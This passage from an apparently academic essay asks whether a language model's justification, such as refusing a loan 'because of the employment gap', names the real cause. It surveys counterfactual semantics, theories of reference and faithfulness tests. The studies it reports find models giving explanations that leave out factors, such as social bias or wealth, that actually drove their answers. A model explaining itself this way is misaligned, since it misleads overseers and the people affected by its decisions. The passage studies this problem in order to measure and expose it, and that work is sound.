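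Chatzi and colleagues choose the Gumbel sampler because it has a property called counterfactual stability. If a change doesn't make the sampled token less probable relative to any of the others, the sampler picks the same token again. For example, suppose "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.4, and the sampler picks "A". It would still have picked "A" if the probability of "A" had been 0.7. Chatzi and colleagues accept that this sampler is a choice and that it may not suit every application.

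### Beckers's objection

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, thinks the fixed-noise method misinterprets what a language model is. One could read a model literally, as a program on a deterministic machine. Its noise comes from a generator that computes random-looking numbers from a starting value, such as the time at which the program runs. What the model would have output on another prompt could then depend on the day it ran, which is irrelevant to anything a user wants to know. One could also read a model as its designers intend, as a system that assigns probabilities to outputs and draws from them at random, however the draw is implemented. In Beckers's view, the fixed-noise method follows neither reading, because it replaces the model's sampler as if that left the model the same and represents a random system as a deterministic one.

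He proposes a simpler semantics based on the intended reading. To find out what a model might have output on a different prompt, run it on that prompt. If the model received prompt x and output y, the probability that it would have output y* on prompt x* is

P*(y* | y, x, x*) = P(y* | x*)

The actual output y doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Every token a language model generates depends on the whole prompt, so on Beckers's account we learn from the run on x only what happened on x. An auditor can apply this to any commercial model without access to its sampler.

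The two approaches give different results for the loan file. This example uses the first set of numbers again and assumes that the model output "Refuse" on the full file. The last column uses the Gumbel sampler, which for two tokens gives the same results as a sampler that always lists "Refuse" first.

| Change to the file | Chance of refusal, Beckers | Chance of refusal, noise held fixed |
|---|---|---|
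| An extra blank line that leaves the probability at 0.90 | 90% | 100% |
| No employment gap | 88% | 98% |
| No postcode | 40% | 44% |
| Neither | 35% | 39% |

The blank line is the hardest case for Beckers. Under his semantics, the model would still have refused the applicant if her file had been unchanged, but adding a blank line that has no effect on the probabilities gives her a one in ten chance of approval. That seems wrong to anyone who thinks her refusal can't have depended on a blank line. Beckers could reply that it didn't, because a different prompt calls for a new draw and nothing in the model connects the new draw with the old one. But then the fact that she might have been approved without the gap is no evidence that the gap was a cause, because she might also have been approved with the blank line. To judge whether the gap was a cause, one has to compare the probabilities,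 88% and 90%.

The fixed-noise method has the opposite fault of making the actual output look harder to change. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token that the model actually produced, as every row of the table shows. In an extreme example from Beckers, a variable takes one of 1,000 equally probable values whatever the input, and its actual value was 1. Counterfactual stability requires that the value would certainly still have been 1 if the input had been different, while Beckers's semantics gives that a probability of 1 in 1,000. This bias is unhelpful to someone looking for changes that would have led to a different output, such as a refused applicant.

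Beckers regards the approaches as compatible, since one can add stability to his semantics as an explicit restriction when a task calls for it. The approaches also give the same effect sizes. Suppose the model reads the full file 100 times, refusing 90 times and approving 10 times. With the noise held fixed, removing the gap turns two of the refusals into approvals and leaves 88 refusals. Beckers's semantics also predicts 88 on average. Removing the postcode instead turns 50 refusals into approvals, including those two.

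They disagree about whether those two refusals differ from the other 88. If the noise counts as part of what happened, the gap made the difference in only two of the refusals, and a bank that kept a record of the noise could tell which two. If Beckers is right, there is no fact about which two they are. On either view, a bank that keeps no record of the noise can tell the applicant that the gap raised her chance of refusal by two percentage points, but it has no grounds for telling her that the gap decided her case.

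## Whether a justification picks out one definite cause

Suppose a language model refuses a loan application and gives the justification "because of the employment gap". An auditor who wants to know whether the gap caused the refusal has to decide what to change. She could edit the dates in the file, or ask what would have happened if the applicant had never been out of work. With access to the network, she could suppress the internal activity that represents the gap, or retrain the model on text in which gaps are unrelated to bad loans. Any of these changes might turn "Refuse" into "Approve", and the justification doesn't specify which of them matters.

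A justification has a determinate causal referent if its because-clause picks out one definite factor or event as the cause of the output. One can argue that the loan justification has none:

1. A justification states what caused an output only if its because-clause picks out one definite factor or event as the cause.
2. "The employment gap" could name words in the prompt, a fact about the applicant, a representation inside the network, or a pattern that the model learned in training.
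3. Each of these is a cause of the output under some intervention.
4. Nothing in the model's use of the phrase selects one of them.
5. So the justification doesn't state what caused the output.

If the argument succeeds, the justification names no cause, so it can't be false in the sense of naming the wrong one, and no experiment could contradict it.

It is doubtful that "employment gap" could refer to any of the four things, because people use the phrase for a period out of work. It doesn't refer to activity in a network, just as "the rain" doesn't refer to activity in the brain of someone who takes an umbrella because of the rain. The applicant's months out of work, the dates in the file and the activity in the network are better seen as stages in one causal chain, and training as what made that chain lead to "Refuse". Someone who names the first stage isn't contradicting someone who names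 a later one.

But one stage can occur without another, as when a clerk's typing error makes the file show a gap that never happened. So it matters whether the phrase has its ordinary meaning when a model prints it, and whether that meaning is precise enough to test.

### Whether words in a model's output refer

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, draws on Saul Kripke's causal theory of reference to argue that names in a model's output refer to the same things as in human writing. Suppose Martha has lived for years with an isolated people and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If Martha then asks who Obama is, her question is about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false. She can refer to him because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to the people who gave it to him.

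Kripke added that anyone who joins the chain must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, but he thinks the intention is needed only to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses, and that anything else that ensures continuity will do. Training does this in a model, because engineers design training to make the model use words as the training text uses them. He extends the argument from names to words such as "water", "gold" and "money", which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples.

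In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that models use words the way people do. A person may call a beach ball red because she sees it, which a model without perception can't do. Many models now accept images, which weakens this example, but Green also mentions apologies and warnings, which Koch doesn't claim that models can make. Koch's account also leaves out words that don't work by referring to samples, such as "all", "not" and presumably "because".

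Green proposes an easier route, using J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act. A speaker performs a phatic act by uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, even without understanding them. Someone who knows only that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", and the words will still mean that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would not form words, because grammar played no part in arranging it. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their ordinary meanings.

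#### Why a word's history may not be enough

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend a simpler view than Koch's, on which a word's history may be enough to make it refer. "Water" refers to H2O, not to a lookalike liquid on another planet, because people on Earth were dealing with H2O as they developed the word. Replying in *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag accepts that this history could explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than the lookalike. But Ostertag argues that it can't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because wherever people encountered water they also encountered oxygen.

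Deferring to chemists doesn't solve the problem, he argues, because their own use of "water" varies. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a reaction will accept ordinary water, but in a study sensitive to isotopes she would mean something stricter. Speakers would have to defer to the right set of uses, and a history alone doesn't determine which set that is.

"Employment gap" has a similar problem. When people have written about employment gaps, there have usually also been months without wages and breaks in a list of dates, so the history of the phrase includes all of these. However, Ostertag's objection is less damaging to Koch, who holds that a model inherits a reference that human writers have already settled. Those writers had intentions, so if they settled that "water" means H2O and not oxygen, training could pass this on. But training can't pass on a distinction that human usage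 never made, such as whether "because of the employment gap" refers to the length of the gap or its date.

#### Whether model outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both Koch's conclusion and Green's. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that models have no such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is, so they take her to mean the equipment, which would make her statement true. Yet most people would judge her statement false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant.

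Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing that could play this part. They say it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is true of the list a token starts with, but the network's layers then change the numbers according to the surrounding text, so the two uses can end up with different numbers. They also argue that any set of such lists is open to endlessly many interpretations. This argument is harder to answer, but it is not enough to establish their conclusion. On their own account, a person's implicit beliefs are internal units that correspond to things and vary with those things' properties. Experiments have to settle whether a network has such units. In one relevant experiment, researchers used probes to read the state of an Othello board from a network's activity.

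Another of their examples is close to the bank's case. If a name in a model's output referred to whoever was the main source of that name in the training text, a model that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer. This is a good objection to the view that training alone determines what a model's words refer to. But Koch also allows a model to pick up a name's reference from a user's message, for the length of that conversation. Similarly, "the employment gap" could get its referent from the file in the model's context, and so refer to this applicant's gap rather than to gaps in general. We would still not know which fact about the gap mattered.

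### Whether the reader can settle the meaning

Even if a model's outputs mean nothing, people learn from reading them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare this to finding an English sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand. The reader pretends that a competent speaker wrote the sentence and gives it what they call an ersatz meaning. When a model answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the reader assumes that "bat" means the animal, because that is the reading she is likely to learn from.

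Green also gives readers a role in helping to determine what a justification means. The meaning of "The metal is not warm enough" depends partly on context, since people keeping a plate of food warm will understand it differently from people working iron. Green doesn't expect models to settle such matters themselves, but thinks that for many purposes it may be enough if their users do.

A reader could settle the meaning of the loan justification, but only before seeing the test results, because someone who chooses the meaning afterwards can defend almost any justification. Suppose the auditor finds that the length of the gap made no difference, but that the word "gap" in the covering letter did. A generous reader could then decide that "the employment gap" had meant the word all along. If the loan officer decides before the test that the phrase means the eight months between two jobs in the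 file, the auditor's finding counts against the justification.

When a reader has to decide what a phrase in a justification means, she supplies part of the claim herself. An applicant may take the phrase to mean her months out of work, while an engineer takes it to mean two dates in the prompt, and one may be right about the cause and the other wrong. Each is testing a hypothesis drawn from the model's text. This is a good way to find out what caused the output, but it doesn't show that the justification stated the cause correctly.

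### Refuse rather than what?

When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton answered, "because that's where the money is". Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use his answer to show that a why-question implies an alternative, which philosophers call its contrast. The person who asked wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing them, but he explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

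The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Ostertag illustrates this with paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. John has paresis, while José and Maryan don't. If only John had untreated syphilis, that explains why he developed paresis and they didn't. If José had untreated syphilis too, John's syphilis doesn't explain why he developed paresis rather than José, though it is still one of the causes of his paresis.

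For the loan model, suppose a third output is possible, "Ask for documents". The file contains an employment gap and a letter in which a former employer confirms the applicant's dates. These probabilities are invented:

| File | "Refuse" | "Approve" | "Ask for documents" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Without the gap | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without the employer's letter | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

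Removing either the gap or the letter makes refusal much less likely, so both are causes of it, but they explain different things. On the full file, "Refuse" is 20 times as probable as "Approve". Removing the letter leaves that ratio unchanged, while removing the gap makes "Approve" almost nine times as probable as "Refuse". The gap therefore explains why the model output "Refuse" rather than "Approve". It doesn't explain why the model output "Refuse" rather than "Ask for documents", because "Refuse" is five times as probable as "Ask for documents" with or without the gap. The letter explains that, because it confirmed her dates and so left little to ask her for.

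Jonathan Schaffer went further, arguing that causation itself involves contrasts in both cause and effect, so that one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. If the model refuses anyone with a gap of more than six months, then a gap of eight months rather than five causes "Refuse" rather than "Approve", but a gap of eight months rather than seven doesn't. "Because of the employment gap" leaves out both alternatives, so on Schaffer's view it isn't a complete causal claim until something supplies them.

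People usually supply the contrast without noticing. Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people do this, using 200 participants and 15 short scenarios. In one set, Sally opens a window in a room she shares with Frank. "Why did Sally open the window?" could mean why she did it rather than Frank, why she didn't leave it closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. One group chose what the questioner meant. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the first group's choices, while neither of the other judgements accounted for much more than a third.

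The researchers then gave four models the same task. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two smaller models agreed in 6 and 5, and random choice among the three options would average 5. Fifteen scenarios is a small sample, and the models might have done better with room to reason, since they had to answer with a single letter. Still, a loan officer who types "Why?" can't assume that the model's answer addresses the contrast she has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that users may have to state that contrast.

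### How specific the cause should be

Even with the contrast settled, a cause can be described more or less specifically. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at anything red. She is shown a scarlet triangle and pecks. It would be odd to say that she pecked because the triangle was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Saying that she pecked because it was coloured is too general, since she wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect: it should include what the effect required and leave out what made no difference. By that standard, Sophie pecked because the triangle was red.

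Proportionality gives a reason to prefer one description of the loan model's input. If the model refuses anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history, "a gap of more than six months" is about right. "A gap of eight months and four days" is too specific, and "something unusual in her work history" is too general. A full list of the network's internal activity would be far too specific, since many other patterns of activity would also have led to "Refuse".

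The auditor can use the same principle to distinguish the file's content from its wording. For example, the auditor could replace "employment gap" in the covering letter with "time between jobs" and leave the dates alone. If the output stays the same through many such rewordings, but changes when the dates are edited to close the gap, the recorded gap is the proportional cause. If the output depends on the word "gap", the word is the proportional cause. The auditor can tell which from the model's behaviour, without guessing whether its justification referred to the content or the wording.

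Proportionality seems too strict as a condition on all causes. "The triangle's being scarlet caused Sophie to peck" sounds true, though it may suggest that she wouldn't have pecked at a crimson one. It sounds better still if the alternative was a blue triangle, so how specific the cause should be depends partly on the contrast. Proportionality works better as advice about which of several true causal statements to give. An applicant needs to hear about the six months, while an engineer who has to repair the network may need the internal details.

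### When one network has several explanations

Those internal details may not be unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logical functions and checked every candidate explanation of how each network did it. One such function, "exactly one of the two inputs is on", can be computed in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to look for each of the two permitted combinations.

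Researchers found that several circuits, or parts of a network, could each reproduce the behaviour of the whole network, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm could fit different parts of it. All of these explanations met the field's usual standards.

Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about one of those standards, causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that pairs each step with some of the network's activity. She then uses activation patching to swap in activity from a different input. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm counts as a description of what the network does. Sutter and colleagues showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable,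 any network fits any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, yet with a powerful enough map they matched an algorithm for it perfectly. A map that powerful can supply the algorithm itself, so the match doesn't show that the model uses it.

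This is a serious problem for a justification like "I multiplied 7 by 13, and that is how I reached the answer". If any map is allowed, the same network could count both as multiplying and as looking the answer up, so nothing could make the sentence false. The maps therefore have to be restricted. Researchers usually allow only linear ones, which compute a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's activity. Sutter and colleagues point out that this relies on an assumption about how networks encode information, and that without it they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

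Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, give another reason not to expect one internal part for each factor that a justification names. They treat each unit of a network, or neuron, as a reason that can support several statements with different strengths. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a given digit, and changed their activity while the network processed images of that digit. For nine of the ten digits, this changed the network's answer every time. So changing a group of neurons can control an output even if each of them also supports other statements. In the loan model, a neuron that responds to long gaps might also respond to the applicant's age. "The representation of the gap" would then loosely describe many neurons that also do other things.

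Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. For some purposes, it may be enough that an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, and several explanations could do this equally well. Their networks were tiny, and nobody can check every candidate explanation of a large language model. But as long as the loan justification is about the file, it doesn't depend on whether there is only one explanation of how the model works. Two circuits that reproduce the model's outputs on every possible file give the same output when the gap is removed. They can differ only in how they get from the file to the output.

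### Who "I" refers to

Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" could refer to either woman, and they think only the speaker's intention can settle which. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but when a model outputs "I recommended refusing because of the employment gap", it isn't clear who or what the speaker is.

The "I" in a model's justification could refer to the model's weights or to the conversation. The same weights may be running in thousands of conversations, producing a recommendation to approve one applicant and a recommendation to refuse another. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, the bank's software switches to a newer model, and the loan officer then asks why. The newer model may output "I recommended refusing", although different weights produced the recommendation. If "I" refers to the weights,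 that sentence is false whatever caused the recommendation, because the newer model didn't make it, but the sentence may be true if "I" refers to the conversation.

"I" could also refer to a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people think of a chat assistant as playing a role. Hamlet stabs through a curtain because he thinks the king is behind it, while the actor playing him does it because the script says to. If the model is playing a careful loan adviser, the gap might be the adviser's reason for refusing even though the postcode caused the output. The justification would then be true in the story without stating what caused the output.

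For a single output, the applicant can ask what caused the word "Refuse" to appear in this conversation, without settling what "I" refers to. To test a more general claim, such as "I always refuse applicants with long gaps", the auditor would have to know whether "I" covers the same weights given other prompts, or only the weights when prompted to act as the loan adviser.

### What has to be fixed

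One could reply to the whole argument that the ordinary human "because" is just as indefinite. When Sally says she opened the window because of the heat, she might mean the temperature of the room or how hot she felt, and a physiologist could add the nerve signals in between. Yet nobody concludes that Sally has failed to state a cause. Her listeners know roughly what she was comparing the heat with, which is enough to see that she was wrong if the room was cold and she opened the window to hear the birds.

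This reply shows that a because-clause doesn't have to pick out exactly one factor at exactly one level, as long as it is settled what would make the justification false. It also shows that the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from the claim that nothing in the model's use of the phrase determines which cause the phrase picks out. Even if that claim is true, the file, the user's question or a decision by the reader may determine it.

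If Sally's listeners are unsure what she meant, they can ask her, and she usually had something in mind. When a loan officer asks a model whether it meant the length of the gap or its date, the model generates another answer, but it may not have meant either before it was asked. The answer can still be useful, because "I meant that the gap was longer than six months" gives the auditor a definite claim to test, whether or not the model had meant it earlier.

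To make the loan justification true or false of the output, someone has to make several choices:

| What to fix | One choice for the loan file |
|---|---|
| The output | The word "Refuse" in this conversation |
| Its alternative | "Approve" |
| The factor | The dates that show eight months out of work |
| What replaces it | Dates that join up |
| How large the effect must be | Enough to make "Approve" the more probable output |

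With these choices, the justification is true of the file with the employer's letter, because removing the gap makes "Approve" more probable than "Refuse". If the alternative is "Ask for documents" instead, the justification is false of the same file, because "Refuse" is still five times as probable as "Ask for documents" after the gap is removed.

These choices aren't available for "91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91", since nobody can vary the equation. Anyone who reads that sentence as a claim about what caused the output has to say which event it refers to, such as a multiplication inside the network, and what evidence would show that it happened.

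## Tests of whether the factors a justification names changed the output

An auditor can test whether an employment gap caused a model to refuse a loan by removing the gap from the loan file and running the model again. If she also checks whether the model's justification mentions the gap, and repeats both steps on many files, she can measure how faithful the justifications are. Researchers have built several tests like this. They usually decide in advance which possible cause to vary, so a test can't catch a justification that leaves out some other cause.

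### Hints and inserted words

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention the influence of a bias. The bias might come from a hint in the prompt that the user favours a particular answer, or from the social group of a person in the question. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that tests the influence of social group, in which a model has to choose between two people with too little information to decide. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about each person, so a model that chose by social group could cite the evidence instead. They found explanations that cited the evidence and left out the social bias, although these were chains of thought and not post-hoc justifications.

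Tests with hints work only while the hints change models' answers. If a newer model ignores a hint, there is no influence for its explanation to mention, and researchers learn nothing about whether the explanation is faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem. It quotes the 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic conceded that it had no viable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

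Also in 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test. As Siegel and colleagues describe it, a program inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the model's answer changes, the inserted word caused the change, and the model's new explanation counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention that word.

For example, Llama 2 70B had to compare "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" with "The horses are scrawny". Its explanation was that the horses could be scrawny or not. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the first sentence shifted the model's answer sharply, and its explanation became "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This explanation passes the test because it mentions the inserted word.

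A model could pass the counterfactual test every time by copying out the whole question as its explanation, because the copy would always contain the inserted word. The test penalises an explanation for omitting a word that changed the answer, but not for including hundreds that didn't. This would be like giving the loan applicant her entire file as the reason for the refusal. The file would include her postcode, but also irrelevant details such as her middle name.

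The test also counts only changes in the most probable answer. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as decisive, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% counts as having no effect.

### Omitting what made no difference

In 2024 Siegel and colleagues proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT) to fix both problems. The inserted word is still the cause under test, but the researchers also measure how far it moved the model's probabilities. If P(x) is the probability of answer x before the insertion and Q(x) its probability afterwards, the total variation distance is

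TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum covers all possible answers. The distance runs from 0 to 1. With only two possible answers, it is the change in the probability of either one. Let M be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the two over many insertions:

CCT = correlation(M, TVD)

A score of 0 means that explanations mention influential words no more often than other words, and a positive score means that they mention influential words more often. Suppose an auditor adds four details to a loan file, one at a time, and they change the probability of refusal by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the justifications mention only the two details with the largest effects, the score is 0.90. If they mention only the most influential detail and one of the least influential, the score is 0.30. If the model copies out the whole file,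 it mentions all four details, and the correlation between mention and effect can't be calculated because mention doesn't vary.

The researchers applied the test to three sizes of Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. They showed each model 20 examples with human explanations, then had it either answer and explain, or explain and answer. One task was e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task of Camburu and colleagues. ECQA consists of common-sense questions with five options, and in ComVE the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. For the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the results were:

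| Task | Post-hoc explanations that omitted a decisive word | CCT, post-hoc | CCT, explaining first |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 | 0.238 |

The explanations for ECQA were the most faithful by the older test (first column of figures), but their correlation is close to zero. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. On e-SNLI, a mention was better evidence that a word had affected the output. Explanations given after the answer scored higher than those given before it on two of the three tasks, so these results don't support the idea that a justification is less faithful simply because it comes after the answer.

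A score of 0.411 describes a tendency across thousands of insertions. It doesn't mean that 41% of the justifications were true, and a reader can't tell from it whether a particular justification named the right factor.

The program also checks only whether the inserted word, or another form of it, appears in the explanation, not whether the explanation cites it as a cause. It would count "I gave no weight to the employment gap" as mentioning the gap but miss "because she spent eight months out of work," which gives the gap as a reason. Siegel and colleagues later tried having language models judge the mentions instead, but early results suggested that this might introduce new errors.

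Another weakness is that random insertions make strange sentences, and a model may explain a strange question differently from an ordinary one. The 2024 study had a language model rate how much sense the edited sentences made and kept the top 20%. For their next study, the researchers checked sentences selected this way, found that many still looked unnatural, and kept only the top 5%.

Inserting one word at a time can also hide overdetermination, where each of several factors is enough to produce the output. If a loan file already contains a gap that is enough for refusal, adding an equally damaging detail hardly changes the probability of refusal, so a justification that mentions the detail will lower the faithfulness score.

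### Larger models and longer explanations

In 2025, Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models from eight families, including Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Half had learned only to continue text, and imitated the human explanations they were shown. The other half were also trained to follow instructions. The researchers made 20,000 insertions for each task. Alongside the original correlational score, they calculated a simpler one based only on whether the model's answer changed, so that others could test commercial models that don't reveal probabilities. The simpler score accounted for 92% of the variation in the original score, compared with 6% for the 2023 counterfactual test.

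Within each family, larger models scored higher. Training models to follow instructions had no consistent effect, as models with that training did best on ECQA and models without it did best on e-SNLI. Much of the difference between the two groups seems to come from the length of their explanations. Longer explanations mention more of the words that changed the answer, but also more of those that didn't. Telling a model to be "very concise" or "very comprehensive" mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other, while larger models made fewer errors of both kinds.

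Siegel and colleagues suggest that larger models' explanations could be more faithful without the models being better at reporting their own workings. If there is one natural way to solve a problem, a competent model will probably use it and a plausible explanation will probably describe it, so the explanation can be faithful even if the model has reported nothing about itself.

A loan officer would be expected to consider an applicant's employment gap and to mention it, so a model that has learned both habits from human text will often name the gap when it mattered. The applicant's postcode is a better test, because a model that only imitates respectable explanations would be unlikely to mention it. Siegel and colleagues propose tasks with several plausible routes to an answer, where researchers could check whether a model reports the route it took.

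### Changing a whole concept

People who ask about a refusal usually want to know about factors such as age or income, and changing one of these may require changing several words. Matton and colleagues therefore tested whole concepts as causes. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They then collected 50 responses to each version from the model being tested, so that they wouldn't mistake random variation in a single response for an effect.

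They measured a concept's causal effect by how much the distribution of answers changed:

effect of a concept = average of KL(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The average covers the different edits to that concept. GPT-4o also judged how often the explanations implied that the concept had influenced the answer, which is closer to citing a cause than merely mentioning the concept would be. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities across its concepts.

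In one example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 who was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits and skills in more than 80% of cases and often cited their ages, but never mentioned gender.

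The main experiment used 30 questions from the social-bias task designed by Turpin and colleagues. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. With so few questions, the estimates are too uncertain to rank the models. The plausible ranges were 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

The explanations' omissions are more revealing than the scores. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man volunteering at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. Asked who was "generally incompetent", GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. All of its explanations implied that the men's tasks had influenced the answer, and none cited the men's wealth. But changing the tasks had almost no effect (0.03), while changing or removing the information about wealth had a large effect (0.64).

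With the information about wealth removed, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o frequently chose the man who asked for help, so the ambiguity they had cited wasn't enough to make them decline to choose. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the models cautious when a question mentions a social group, and that the explanations omit this. The explanations also left out a social bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was the rich one, both models became more likely to call him incompetent. Across the dataset, GPT-3.5's explanations left out social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, although GPT-3.5 had the higher score.

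On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had a larger effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers than any other concept in the question, at 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

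Both experiments show that an explanation can omit a factor that influenced the answer, even when the model writes the explanation before answering. The results aren't direct evidence about justifications written after the answer.

Changing only one concept can also produce an impossible case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, one such edit to a medical record changed a patient's age to between 30 and 39 but left in the statement that she had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Another edit promoted an employee to executive but left the salary at entry level. A model's response to such a record may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

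### Predicting the model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids impossible cases by using pairs of records that both come from real data. Its measure relies on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour. If an explanation truly describes how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. The test has four steps:

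1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a similar record in the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the second question. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
4. The first model answers the second question, and the researchers check both predictions.

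The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 74.0% of the time without Claude Opus 4.5's explanations and 81.4% of the time with them, they have gained 7.4 of a possible 26 percentage points, an NSG of about 28%. An NSG of zero means that the explanations don't help, and a negative NSG means that they make predictions worse.

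The researchers tested 18 models from 2025 on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven datasets were about health, employment, income or bank marketing, and the seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors. Whether the answer or the explanation came first varied at random, so the results mix post-hoc justifications with explanations written before the answer.

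| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
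| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

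Every model's explanations helped. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation shown to users was more useful than the chain of thought, perhaps because it averaged 135 words rather than 722.

Some results were well below these averages. On the driving dilemmas, the average score was only 6.0%, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so a predictor would have done better without its explanations. The average was highest on diabetes records, at 42.8%.

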